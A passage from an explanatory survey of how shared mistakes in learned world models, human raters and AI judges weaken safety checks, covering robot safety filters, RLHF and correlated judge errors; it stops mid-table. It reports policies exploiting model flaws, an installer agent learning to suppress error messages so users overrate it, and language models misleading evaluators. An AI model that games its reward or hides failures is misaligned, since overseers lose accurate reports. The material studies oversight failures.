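More recent work narrows the claim and sharpens it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that no agent of a common type keeps its failure rate below any fixed level on all goals, however deep, unless it is optimal. The original proof needs competence only at a small set of goals, so it survives. But Lu and colleagues conclude that developers should certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their bound for a certified transition is

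1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With n = 100, δ = 0.01 and P = 0.25, this bound is 0.007, about a ninth of the earlier one. However, the algorithm takes the true value of P as an input and checks the agent against it. It can show that an agent knows what its engineers know about a transition, but it can't provide information the engineers lack. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) derives another bound for agents that model only part of their environment.

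These theorems also take the list of states as given, and for ontology that assumption matters more than the size of any error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the true state. The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent that can't tell whether it has reached a goal must still know the odds of reaching each one to choose well between them. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A cart that engineers judge by its scanner readings can therefore earn a perfect record without having any concept of a glass door.

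### Accurate predictions from the wrong concepts

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the laws behind its data. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, it explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

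Anyone who predicts orbits with Newton's laws can also state the force on each planet. So the researchers trained the network a little further to predict forces, using 1 percent of the true values for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to look for a formula that matched its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all physically meaningless. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

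Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, and about 90 percent of the top predictions were legal. They then gave each network small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and measured whether it treated identical boards alike and different boards differently. A score of 1 is perfect.

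| Transformer | Treats identical boards alike | Treats different boards differently |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Not trained on Othello moves | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Learning the game made the transformer worse at telling boards apart. All the networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often drew an incorrect board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

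Training a network to predict what comes next puts little pressure on it to keep a distinction that doesn't affect what comes next, however much the distinction matters to people. A learned model could therefore come to treat a fire exit as a wall.

The networks in these experiments were small and trained on one narrow kind of data. The tests also measured how the networks handled new tasks, and a network may contain information that it doesn't use for those tasks. The failure is not inevitable, since Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that recovered Newton's law from orbital data after its designers changed its architecture. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for the cause of the failure in the kinds of pattern that transformers tend to find.

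The results are consistent with the main theorem from Richens and colleagues at DeepMind, which applies to agents that are skilled at many long goals. Vafa and colleagues tested networks that had learned to predict one step at a time, and Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions need not learn how its environment works. An AI agent that succeeds at varied work over several days has passed a far harder test than an orbit predictor has. Still, good predictions alone are weak evidence that a model contains the concepts a specification needs.

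*Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives a reason why more of the same data may not help. Its proof uses an agent with three actions and a world model that is exactly right about the one action it always takes. The agent does worse than it could, either because its model is wrong about another action or because it never considers the best one. No record of its past behavior, however long, can show how much of the shortfall is due to each cause. A perfect fit to past operation therefore can't justify a certificate for actions the agent hasn't tried.

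### A proof in human concepts about an alien system

A proof can be valid without anyone understanding the system's concepts. If the engineers' world model is a sound over-approximation and the specification covers every harm they care about, strange reasoning inside the policy can't make it unsafe.

The system's concepts matter when its behavior depends on something that the engineers' model leaves out. Soares describes a real case from 2002, in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. In an abstract model of the circuit board, the algorithm would have produced a self-contained oscillator. On the real board, it turned some of the printed tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby machines. The optimization succeeded by its own measure but produced a device that nobody wanted. It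 did not take an alien intelligence to find this solution, because an evolutionary search could use properties of the hardware that the engineers had not listed. The same gap in their model would have undermined a proof about the abstract circuit, which would not have covered the radio, and also left the training goal open to an unwanted solution.

The concepts also matter when engineers take the world model from an AI system. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from capable agents for safety work, since such agents may understand environments that people can't model. A verifier could then use knowledge that its engineers lack. But if the verifier checks an agent against a model extracted from that same agent, the agent's mistakes affect both its behavior and the proof.

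Sharing concepts with the system would help engineers find "person" or "exit" in such a model and write a specification that refers to the right thing. But it would not make the two safeguards independent, because a system that shares its engineers' concepts may also miss the same dangers. A system with different concepts might represent a danger the engineers missed, but they would benefit only if they could translate what it represents. Otherwise, a plan could be proven to meet the specification even though the system's own model predicts that it will end in disaster.

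Developers can test a translation on cases where appearance and truth differ. The vault's owners could stage thefts behind fake screens, record where the diamond went, and see which reporter they have. That would give them labels that don't depend on what the camera shows, at least for tricks people know how to stage.

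## Robot experiments with a shared learned world model

Robot researchers can easily check a learned world model by running a policy in the model and then on a robot, and comparing the results. They can also train both a policy and the component that judges its safety inside the same model, so their experiments come closest to directly testing whether one mistake in the model can cause both to fail.

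In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to predict a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, then trained an agent entirely in this learned version of the game. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. One version of the agent averaged 2,086 in the learned game but 193 in the real one, slightly worse than an agent that moves at random. It had found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the learned game from firing. Testing the agent in the learned game would have missed this failure, because the agent's score there was nearly perfect.

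Making the predictions more random helped, because the agent could no longer rely on any particular flaw. At the best level of randomness, the agent scored 918 in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one.

### How a latent safety filter judges an action

Safety filters for simple machines calculate with known equations of motion. For a robot that sees through cameras and handles loose objects, some engineers use a latent safety filter instead. It works on the latent state of a learned world model, which is the model's internal summary of the situation. The filter has five parts:

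1. The encoder turns the latest camera images, together with the model's previous prediction, into a latent state z.
2. The learned dynamics predict the next latent state from z and a proposed action.
3. The margin function l(z) measures how far the situation is from failure. It is a classifier that engineers train on recordings labeled safe or unsafe, and a negative value means failure.
4. The safety value function V(z) estimates the lowest margin the robot will ever reach from z if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means that failure is already unavoidable.
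5. The fallback policy picks the action that leads to the highest V.

The value function has to satisfy

V(z) = min{ l(z), max V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over all possible actions. In words, a state is only as safe as the worse of the present moment and the best available future. Engineers train V and the fallback policy together, by trial and error inside the model's predictions. In operation, the filter lets the robot's ordinary policy act as long as V for the predicted next state stays above a threshold. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

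Suppose the warehouse cart had such a filter, with the distance to the shelf as its margin. At 2 m/s and 1 m from the shelf, a model with braking set at 4 m/s² gives V = 0.5 m, since the cart could stop half a meter short. The filter would therefore let the cart drive on. But the cart needs 2 m to stop on the wet floor, so the true V is negative and a crash is certain.

The same calculation can support a formal guarantee when the equations are known, but with learned dynamics it yields only an estimate. A latent safety filter therefore serves as a verifier without providing a proof. An error in the dynamics causes V to rate unsafe actions as safe, and the fallback policy, which relies on V, may also choose the wrong recovery action.

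### A car that moves faster than its model predicts

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested these filters on a world model with a known error in its dynamics. A simulated car drives among obstacles. Its world model learned from 1,500 recorded drives, with images, actions and collision labels. Cao and Bansal then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings.

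The filter gets the car's position from each new image, but V is still based on the car traveling at its normal speed from there. The filter therefore overestimates how much room the car has left to turn. The car hit an obstacle with each of three existing filters.

LatentSafe, the basic design of the three, comes from *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) and has no defense against a wrong model. The other two each have a warning signal, but neither responded in time.

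*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced UNISafe, which relies on ensemble disagreement. Several networks predict the next latent state, and if their predictions differ by more than a calibrated threshold, the filter treats the state as unsafe. Networks trained on the same data are expected to make similar predictions in familiar situations and different ones in unfamiliar situations. But all of these networks had learned from drives at normal speed, so they could share the same errors, like the two teams that build separate models from the same recordings. Suppose three networks predict that the car will advance 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02 m, and it actually advances 1.5 m. Their predictions differ by at most 0.04 m, but each is wrong by about half a meter. In the experiment, disagreement stayed below the threshold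 until the collision, and a map of it across the floor showed that it was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside.

ACoFi, from *Safe Control Using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), checks the value function for consistency by comparing an action's value with a value recalculated one step later. It becomes stricter if the earlier value was too high. In the slippery zone, the later value was at least as high as the earlier one for several steps, so by the filter's estimate the car was getting safer as it sped towards the obstacle. Both values came from training in the same wrong dynamics, so they could be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

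Cao and Bansal cite *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) on a general weakness of ensembles, which can give low uncertainty estimates when their predictions share a bias. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) takes a more hopeful position in its title. But the car's training data alone would have provided little basis for a forecast, because no car in the 1,500 recordings sped up.

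### Correcting the filter from observed errors

Cao and Bansal propose a correction that uses evidence from outside the model. At every step, the filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new images. This prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone.

The filter keeps a list of past errors and picks a radius large enough to cover most of them. It then finds the lowest V among the latent states within that radius of the next prediction, and judges the proposed action by this worst-case value. When the model predicts well, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, the radius grew, the worst-case value dropped, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

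Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. The engineers choose how often the error may exceed the radius, for example in 20 percent of steps. With the settings in the paper, each step where it does (a miss) lowers a control parameter by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and each step without a miss raises the parameter by 0.01, which lets the radius shrink. These adjustments balance when one step in five is a miss. A cap on the radius, calibrated on earlier runs, keeps the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing physical. The radius starts at the cap because the filter has no errors to adjust to yet.

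There is a theorem about this radius. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, it implies that with probability at least 95 percent, the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

of T steps. For a run of 100 steps that is 47 percent, and for a very long run it approaches 30 percent. A single bad step can topple a vase, so this is a statement about how well the radius tracks the error and not a safety guarantee. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. As Cao and Bansal acknowledge, that can fail if the calibration runs contain no recovery maneuvers, which the filter itself causes.

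A step can still be unsafe when the radius covers the error. The search includes states worse than the predicted one, but V was trained in the wrong dynamics, so its values for those states are also affected. In the slippery zone, every value in the search is calculated for a car at normal speed. The method works when the pessimism about the car's state is large enough to offset the optimism about its speed.

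The filter also depends on the encoder. If the latent state cannot represent a hazard such as the glass door, the filter misses it, just as a monitor with a proof would.

### An arm, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal next tried the filters on a simulated robot arm that has to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted attempts, of which 1,714 were safe and 1,286 failed. In one set of tests, the model had only the errors that remained after ordinary training. In one example, these errors made LatentSafe intervene only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. Over the whole set, the corrected filter had the fewest failures and completed the task about as often as the others.

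In another set of experiments, the researchers deliberately made the model worse by changing its time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, or by feeding it images up to four steps old. The corrected filter then had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but often because the arm stalled. The networks in its ensemble had made similar predictions for the car, but their predictions constantly diverged for the arm's more complicated movements, so the filter kept switching to the fallback policy. The corrected filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the arm's ordinary policy had not been trained to resume after an interruption.

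Disagreement in an ensemble can therefore overstate or understate the networks' error, because it measures how unfamiliar a situation is to them, and unfamiliarity only partly matches error.

The test used a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. A run fails if the tomato lands anywhere else. The world model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed attempts in which a human controlled the arm. The arm then replayed 40 recorded movements, 20 that had succeeded and 20 that had failed, in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

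| Condition | Result for movements that would have failed |
|---|---|
| Like the training data | All four filters rescued a significant number |
| Sudden, forceful throw | The corrected filter and UNISafe rescued many, LatentSafe and ACoFi few |
| Images two-thirds of a second old | The best existing filter rescued half as many as the corrected one |

With stale images, the ensemble again stayed below its threshold. Cao and Bansal suggest that an old image looks familiar, so the networks' predictions agree even though the situation has changed. The correction takes about 40 milliseconds per step, against roughly 18 for the other filters, which is still fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees. Each group had only 20 recordings, so a single rescue changes a result by five percentage points.

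The value function and the fallback policy were trained in the world model. The simulated arm's ordinary policy learned from 600 separate simulated runs, and the real arm had no ordinary policy, only replays. So these experiments are good evidence that one wrong world model can weaken both the value function that judges safety and the fallback policy used in emergencies. They do not test whether the same error would also have made the ordinary policy dangerous, which would require training that policy in the world model too.

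### Learned models as judges of whole policies

A latent safety filter evaluates one action at a time. Developers also use learned models to evaluate whole policies, as Google DeepMind did with its video generator. They usually compare a policy's success rate in the model with its success rate on a robot or in a conventional simulator.

That comparison can hide the error that matters most for safety, which is predicting success when the policy actually fails. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50 of 100 real trials, and a model wrongly predicts success for 10 of the failures and failure for 10 of the successes. The predicted success rate is still exactly 50%, even though the model missed one in five failures.

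*DreamTrue* (2026) gives an idea of how often this happens. It fed 240 action sequences from four policies to video models and compared the predicted outcomes with those in a conventional simulator. For an ordinary video model, the best-fitting line was

predicted success rate = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087.

By this line, a policy that never succeeds would have a success rate of about 9 percent in the model, because the model often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Further training to make the predictions follow the robot's actions reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

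Other world models also overestimated how well robot policies performed. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) ran three policies on three tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, and both world models it compared made the tasks easier than they were on the real robot. The test was small, with five real trials for each policy and task. *WorldGym* (2025) evaluated a policy that had helped collect the model's training data, and on one group of tasks the estimate was close to the policy's true success rate. When the researchers added random noise to the policy's actions, the model greatly overestimated how well the policy did. The estimate was less reliable for behavior unlike the training data, where a safety evaluation is most useful.

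*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem on a larger scale. The researchers collected 324,000 short predicted segments from world models that more than 100 teams had entered in a public competition, joined them into full episodes, and had people compare the outcomes with real robot trials. In tests on four tasks, the competition models often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible even when the robot had acted badly. The researchers' own model came closer to the real success rates, but they still list optimism about failures that involve contact as an unsolved problem. Their four-point scale measures overall accuracy, so a model gets the same low marks for showing a failure as a success as it does for showing a success as a failure.

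Some standard measures of video quality were misleading. A model that ignores the robot's actions and produces a motionless video scores very well on background stability, yet competition entries with more stable backgrounds tended to predict the outcome less well (a correlation of −0.45).

The optimism plausibly comes from the training data, a problem *WorldGuide* (2026) calls success bias. A model trained only on expert demonstrations has no examples of failed grasps, so it predicts success whatever the robot does. Policies often learn from the same demonstrations, which leaves the policy with no practice handling a slipping object and the model that evaluates it predicting that objects do not slip. *WorldGuide* trains its model on data that includes many failures, which helps with both problems.

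Learned world models can also underestimate how well a policy performs. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies whose true success rates, measured in a conventional simulator, ranged from 29 to 85 percent. A publicly available video model, adapted to the tasks, underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly and was never off by more than 7 points. This is the strongest evidence in favor of learned evaluators, though the policies differed widely in skill and the true success rates themselves came from a simulator.

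Overrating bad policies and underrating good ones both make policies look more alike than they are. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, found something similar when they changed the scene instead of the policy. They looked for pairs of nearly identical scenes where a small difference, such as an object moved a few centimeters, lowered a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. They then had seven world models predict the change in success rate for 60 such pairs. The models understated the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2 percent).

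In one case, a policy picked up a bottle every time when the bottle was at −60 degrees, and never at −80 degrees. Of the seven models, two predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. Those four must have shown successes at an angle where the policy always failed. An engineer who used any of the seven to map where the policy is safe would have put the boundary in the wrong place or missed it.

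The models were also poor at predicting how policies fail. Zhang and colleagues sorted failures into bad plans, such as reaching for the wrong object, and bad execution, such as dropping an object. The predicted frequencies were off by 16 to 34 points on average, compared with 6 points when the trials were repeated in the reference simulator. In a task where a robot had to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed mostly at grasping the smallest block, in 66 percent of trials. One world model predicted this failure in only 6 percent of trials and predicted that most failures would come later, when the robot set a block down, so a developer who trusted it would have worked on the wrong skill.

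Correlations between predicted and true success rates were much lower here than in most papers that introduce a new evaluator. The best of the seven models reached 0.60, compared with 0.94 for a repeat of the reference trials. The choice of policies may explain part of the difference, since policies that differ widely in skill are easier to rank. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that agreement on familiar policies does not carry over to a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

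Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, changed how a model learns its latent states and turns them back into images. At the same training budget, this raised the model's correlation with real robot results by up to 0.45.

Using a world model only to choose among a few finished policies may not prevent exploitation. For reward functions, a theorem guarantees that nearly any finite list of policies has a useful, imperfect substitute for the true reward function that never reverses the true ranking of those policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by counterexample that the same conditions do not guarantee such a substitute for a world model.

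### Policies trained and scored in one model

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) come close to the full experiment in *World-Gymnast*. They took a policy that had learned from human demonstrations, trained it further inside the WorldGym world model, scored it there, and then tested it on real robots. During the further training, the policy acted for up to 40 steps in a video that the world model generated. The only reward came from GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, which watched the video and judged whether the robot had completed the task.

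On tasks held out from training, the score inside the world model rose from 58 to 74 percent. Sharma and colleagues used WorldGym partly to make sure that a policy was safe to try on a robot, so the model served as both training ground and safety check. The real robots then provided an independent evaluation, with 50 trials for each task:

| Real task | Before further training | Trained in a conventional simulator | Trained in the learned model |
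|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The average success rate rose from 28.5 to 67.5 percent. The conventional simulator, which contained replicas of these scenes, produced an average of 45 percent. Training and scoring in the same learned model did not lead to a bad policy here, even though the generated videos had visible defects. This is evidence against the idea that a shared learned model usually makes both safeguards fail.

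The study is weaker evidence about safety. The real tasks differed from those scored in the world model, so the results do not show how much the model overestimated the performance of the policy trained in it. They also measure how often the robot completes a task rather than how often it acts dangerously. The best policy still failed the drawer task in about four trials out of ten, and 50 trials are too few to detect a dangerous act that happens once in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit "hallucinated physics" and call for rigorous safety verification before anyone uses them where safety is critical.

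A more informative experiment would take two policies, one trained in the model and one trained elsewhere, and score both on the same tasks in the model and on a robot. If the model overrates the policy trained elsewhere by 5 points and the policy trained in it by 25, the extra 20 points suggest that the second policy learned to exploit the model's errors. Scoring both policies in a second model, built from different recordings, would show whether a cheaper check than robot trials can detect this. Wang and colleagues warn that when one system both generates and evaluates actions, shared data and internal representations create a common-mode failure, another name for a common-cause failure.

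Policies do exploit such errors. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a policy trained to make a humanoid robot move a box learned to keep the robot's hand away from it. In the world model, the box then slid towards the hand as if pulled by an invisible force. The training reward counted this as success, and so would any evaluation in the same model. *WoVR* (2026) shows a case where the model predicts a firm grasp but the real gripper misses. *WoVR* made the model more stable over long predictions and limited how far training could rely on those predictions, and its policies improved in simulation and on real robots.

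The humanoid's designers repaired their model by running the exploiting policy on the actual robot, recording what happened when the hand stayed away from the box, and training the model on those recordings. The model then stopped predicting the invisible force. Sharma and colleagues did something similar with about 100 real runs per task. The policy they then trained in the updated model closed the drawer 95 percent of the time, up from 62 percent. Both repairs added missing real data from the situations that policies reach when they are optimized against the model.

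These experiments don't prove anything about open-ended AI systems, such as an agent that manages a company's computers for months. The robots did one short task at a time, and a person or a camera could tell within a minute whether the tomato was in the can. The most reliable way to correct the model's mistake was to let the robot act on it and record the result. This is harmless when the mistake is about a hand and a box, but a developer who suspects that a policy exploits an error about a power grid can't safely check by running the policy on the real grid.

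## Experiments with mistaken supervisors

While a robot trained in a simulator picks up the simulator's mistakes, language models, the systems behind chatbots and many AI agents, more often pick up the mistakes of whoever grades them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and an algorithm trains the language model to score well on the reward model. The training therefore depends on what the evaluators believe the system did. If the same people also write the safety specification, or if one AI model both grades outputs during training and checks the result, the same mistake can affect both training and verification.

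The experiments on this question use a person's verdict, an AI judge or a second simulator as the check, not a formal proof. They are therefore evidence about mistakes that training shares with evaluation, and only indirectly about mistakes that training shares with a proof.

### An installer that hides its errors

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns from people who see only part of what happened. In its main example, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then the CUDA toolkit, and the user reads only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally, skip it, or run the installer with a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

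Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 5 points, a visible failure −3, and a hidden failure −5, because the user then relies on broken software. Skipping CUDA is worth 0. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the user thinks a hidden failure and a skipped step are equally likely, so they value the run at −2.5.

| Agent's choice | Value if it succeeds | Value if it fails | True average | Average by the user's estimate |
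|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 5 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 5 | −5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Skip CUDA | – | – | 0 | −2.5 |

Installing normally is best, but hiding errors looks better to the user as long as they think the chance of a hidden failure is below 60 percent, and RLHF learns only from the user's choices. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their own version of this example, the agents switched from hiding errors to normal installation exactly where the theory predicted.

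The general result concerns two averages. Let J be the true average value of a policy and J_obs the average that the evaluators would estimate. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overrate its runs, counting a run they don't overrate as zero, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underrate them. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

For the agent that hides errors, this is 0 + 1.25 − 0. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's, meaning that it looks better partly because people overrate it more. It shows overjustification if its E⁻ and J are both lower, meaning that it corrects people's doubts but does worse overall. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

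Their theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what people see. Suppose RLHF's best policy maximizes J_obs but not J, and the truly best policy maximizes J but not J_obs. RLHF's policy then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, a lower E⁻, which is overjustification, or both.

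Overjustification comes from users' suspicion. In a second example, an installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so the user assumes the agent skipped the step. The agent therefore learns to print a long log, even though the user would rather not read it.

Suppose the user also writes a specification for the installer that requires the log to contain no error messages. Hiding a failure meets this requirement, so a verifier would pass the same policy that RLHF rewarded. A user who knew about the suppressing command could instead require every error to appear in the log, and the verifier would then reject the policy. If the user misjudged the runs because they were short of time, a specification written later and more carefully may well be right, but more time won't help a user who has never heard that errors can be suppressed.

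### Correcting for what supervisors believe

Developers who know what an evaluator believes can look for values that would explain the evaluator's choices given those beliefs, instead of assuming that the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings of their two examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the corrected version found it in three, one of them by luck.

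In the fourth setting, the learner could not recover the user's values even with perfect knowledge of the user's beliefs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the learner can infer only an average value for the two cases from the user's choices. It could give a very high value to succeeding with errors hidden and still explain every choice. Lang and colleagues prove that where no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

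In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model a person's beliefs about a limited list of features, because it isn't realistic to write down their beliefs about every possible history of a computer system. They discuss a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to blocking the camera's view.

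In the model, a run's true value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight for how much the person cares about it. The person's rating applies the same weights to the features they believe the run had. In the warehouse cart example, the two features are deliveries and blocked fire exits. If the cart's owner never believes that an exit is blocked, that feature is zero in every rating, and no number of ratings can reveal its weight. Two recordings are enough to reveal it if they are identical except that in one the owner can see a blocked exit. In general, the ratings determine the true value of every possible run when the person's beliefs about all the recordings, added and subtracted in suitable proportions, can produce every combination of features that can occur.

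Nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute list is enough if a linear formula translates it into the person's features in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest building the list from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments, and it replaces the problem of a mistaken supervisor with the problem of translating an AI model's concepts.

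### A disputed experiment with real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the best-known test on people, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct.

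| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The programming task closely resembles the situation that the shared-cause argument describes. In a pilot study, people wrote two or three simple tests to check each program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset, so that the reward had the same weakness as the human checks. Before RLHF, wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though those tests were not used in training. Training and human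 evaluation both relied on the assumption that a program is correct if it handles easy cases.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on much of this. They found that the reward models in the question task never saw the story and so could reward only how convincing an answer sounded. The language model saw too little of each story to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. When they ran the original code themselves, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98 percent of the time. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off.

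Chandna and colleagues then repeated the question task with the general reward, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story for both models. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas the original experiment had shown no gain. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with people or rerun the programming task. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

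The original numbers are therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The repeat does support a narrower claim, which is the one that matters for shared mistakes. Training made the answers more accurate when the story was available, but had no basis for improving accuracy when it was missing. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial products trained on user feedback.

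### How often AI models share mistakes

Developers increasingly have AI models do the grading, partly because people can't keep up. A second AI model can then check the result, but this helps less the more the two models' errors overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. For 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, the average was 60 percent, against 33 percent if they picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had nine wrong options, the average was 42 percent, against 13 percent at random. Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and designs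 differed.

The rate at which two models agree has to be corrected for their accuracy, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of questions. Two equally accurate models that do so on 91 percent of questions get a score of 0.5, because 91 is halfway between the 82 percent expected by chance and 100 percent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this score to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability that each model gives to each answer. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when only models from different developers were compared. Question difficulty explained little of this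 trend.

These overlaps distort grading. A judge without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as right if the judge would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own company. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as 71 percent correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67 percent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama scored 51 percent. Every judge gave models that resembled it higher marks than their accuracy explained.

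Using a panel of judges helps less than the number of judges suggests. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This formula measures how much averaging reduces random error, so it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. With ρ at 0.39, the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A unanimous verdict was right 91 percent of the time.

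Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Human annotators also share errors on these items, but the same formula gives a value of 5.8 for the annotators.

A panel can still be worth having. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, but the one in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, beat all 21 of its members. Those members were different combinations of models and prompts, and together they were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges. In that study, changing the model family helped far more than changing the prompt.

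More recent models overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better, and compared their choices with trusted labels. These are the results for 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
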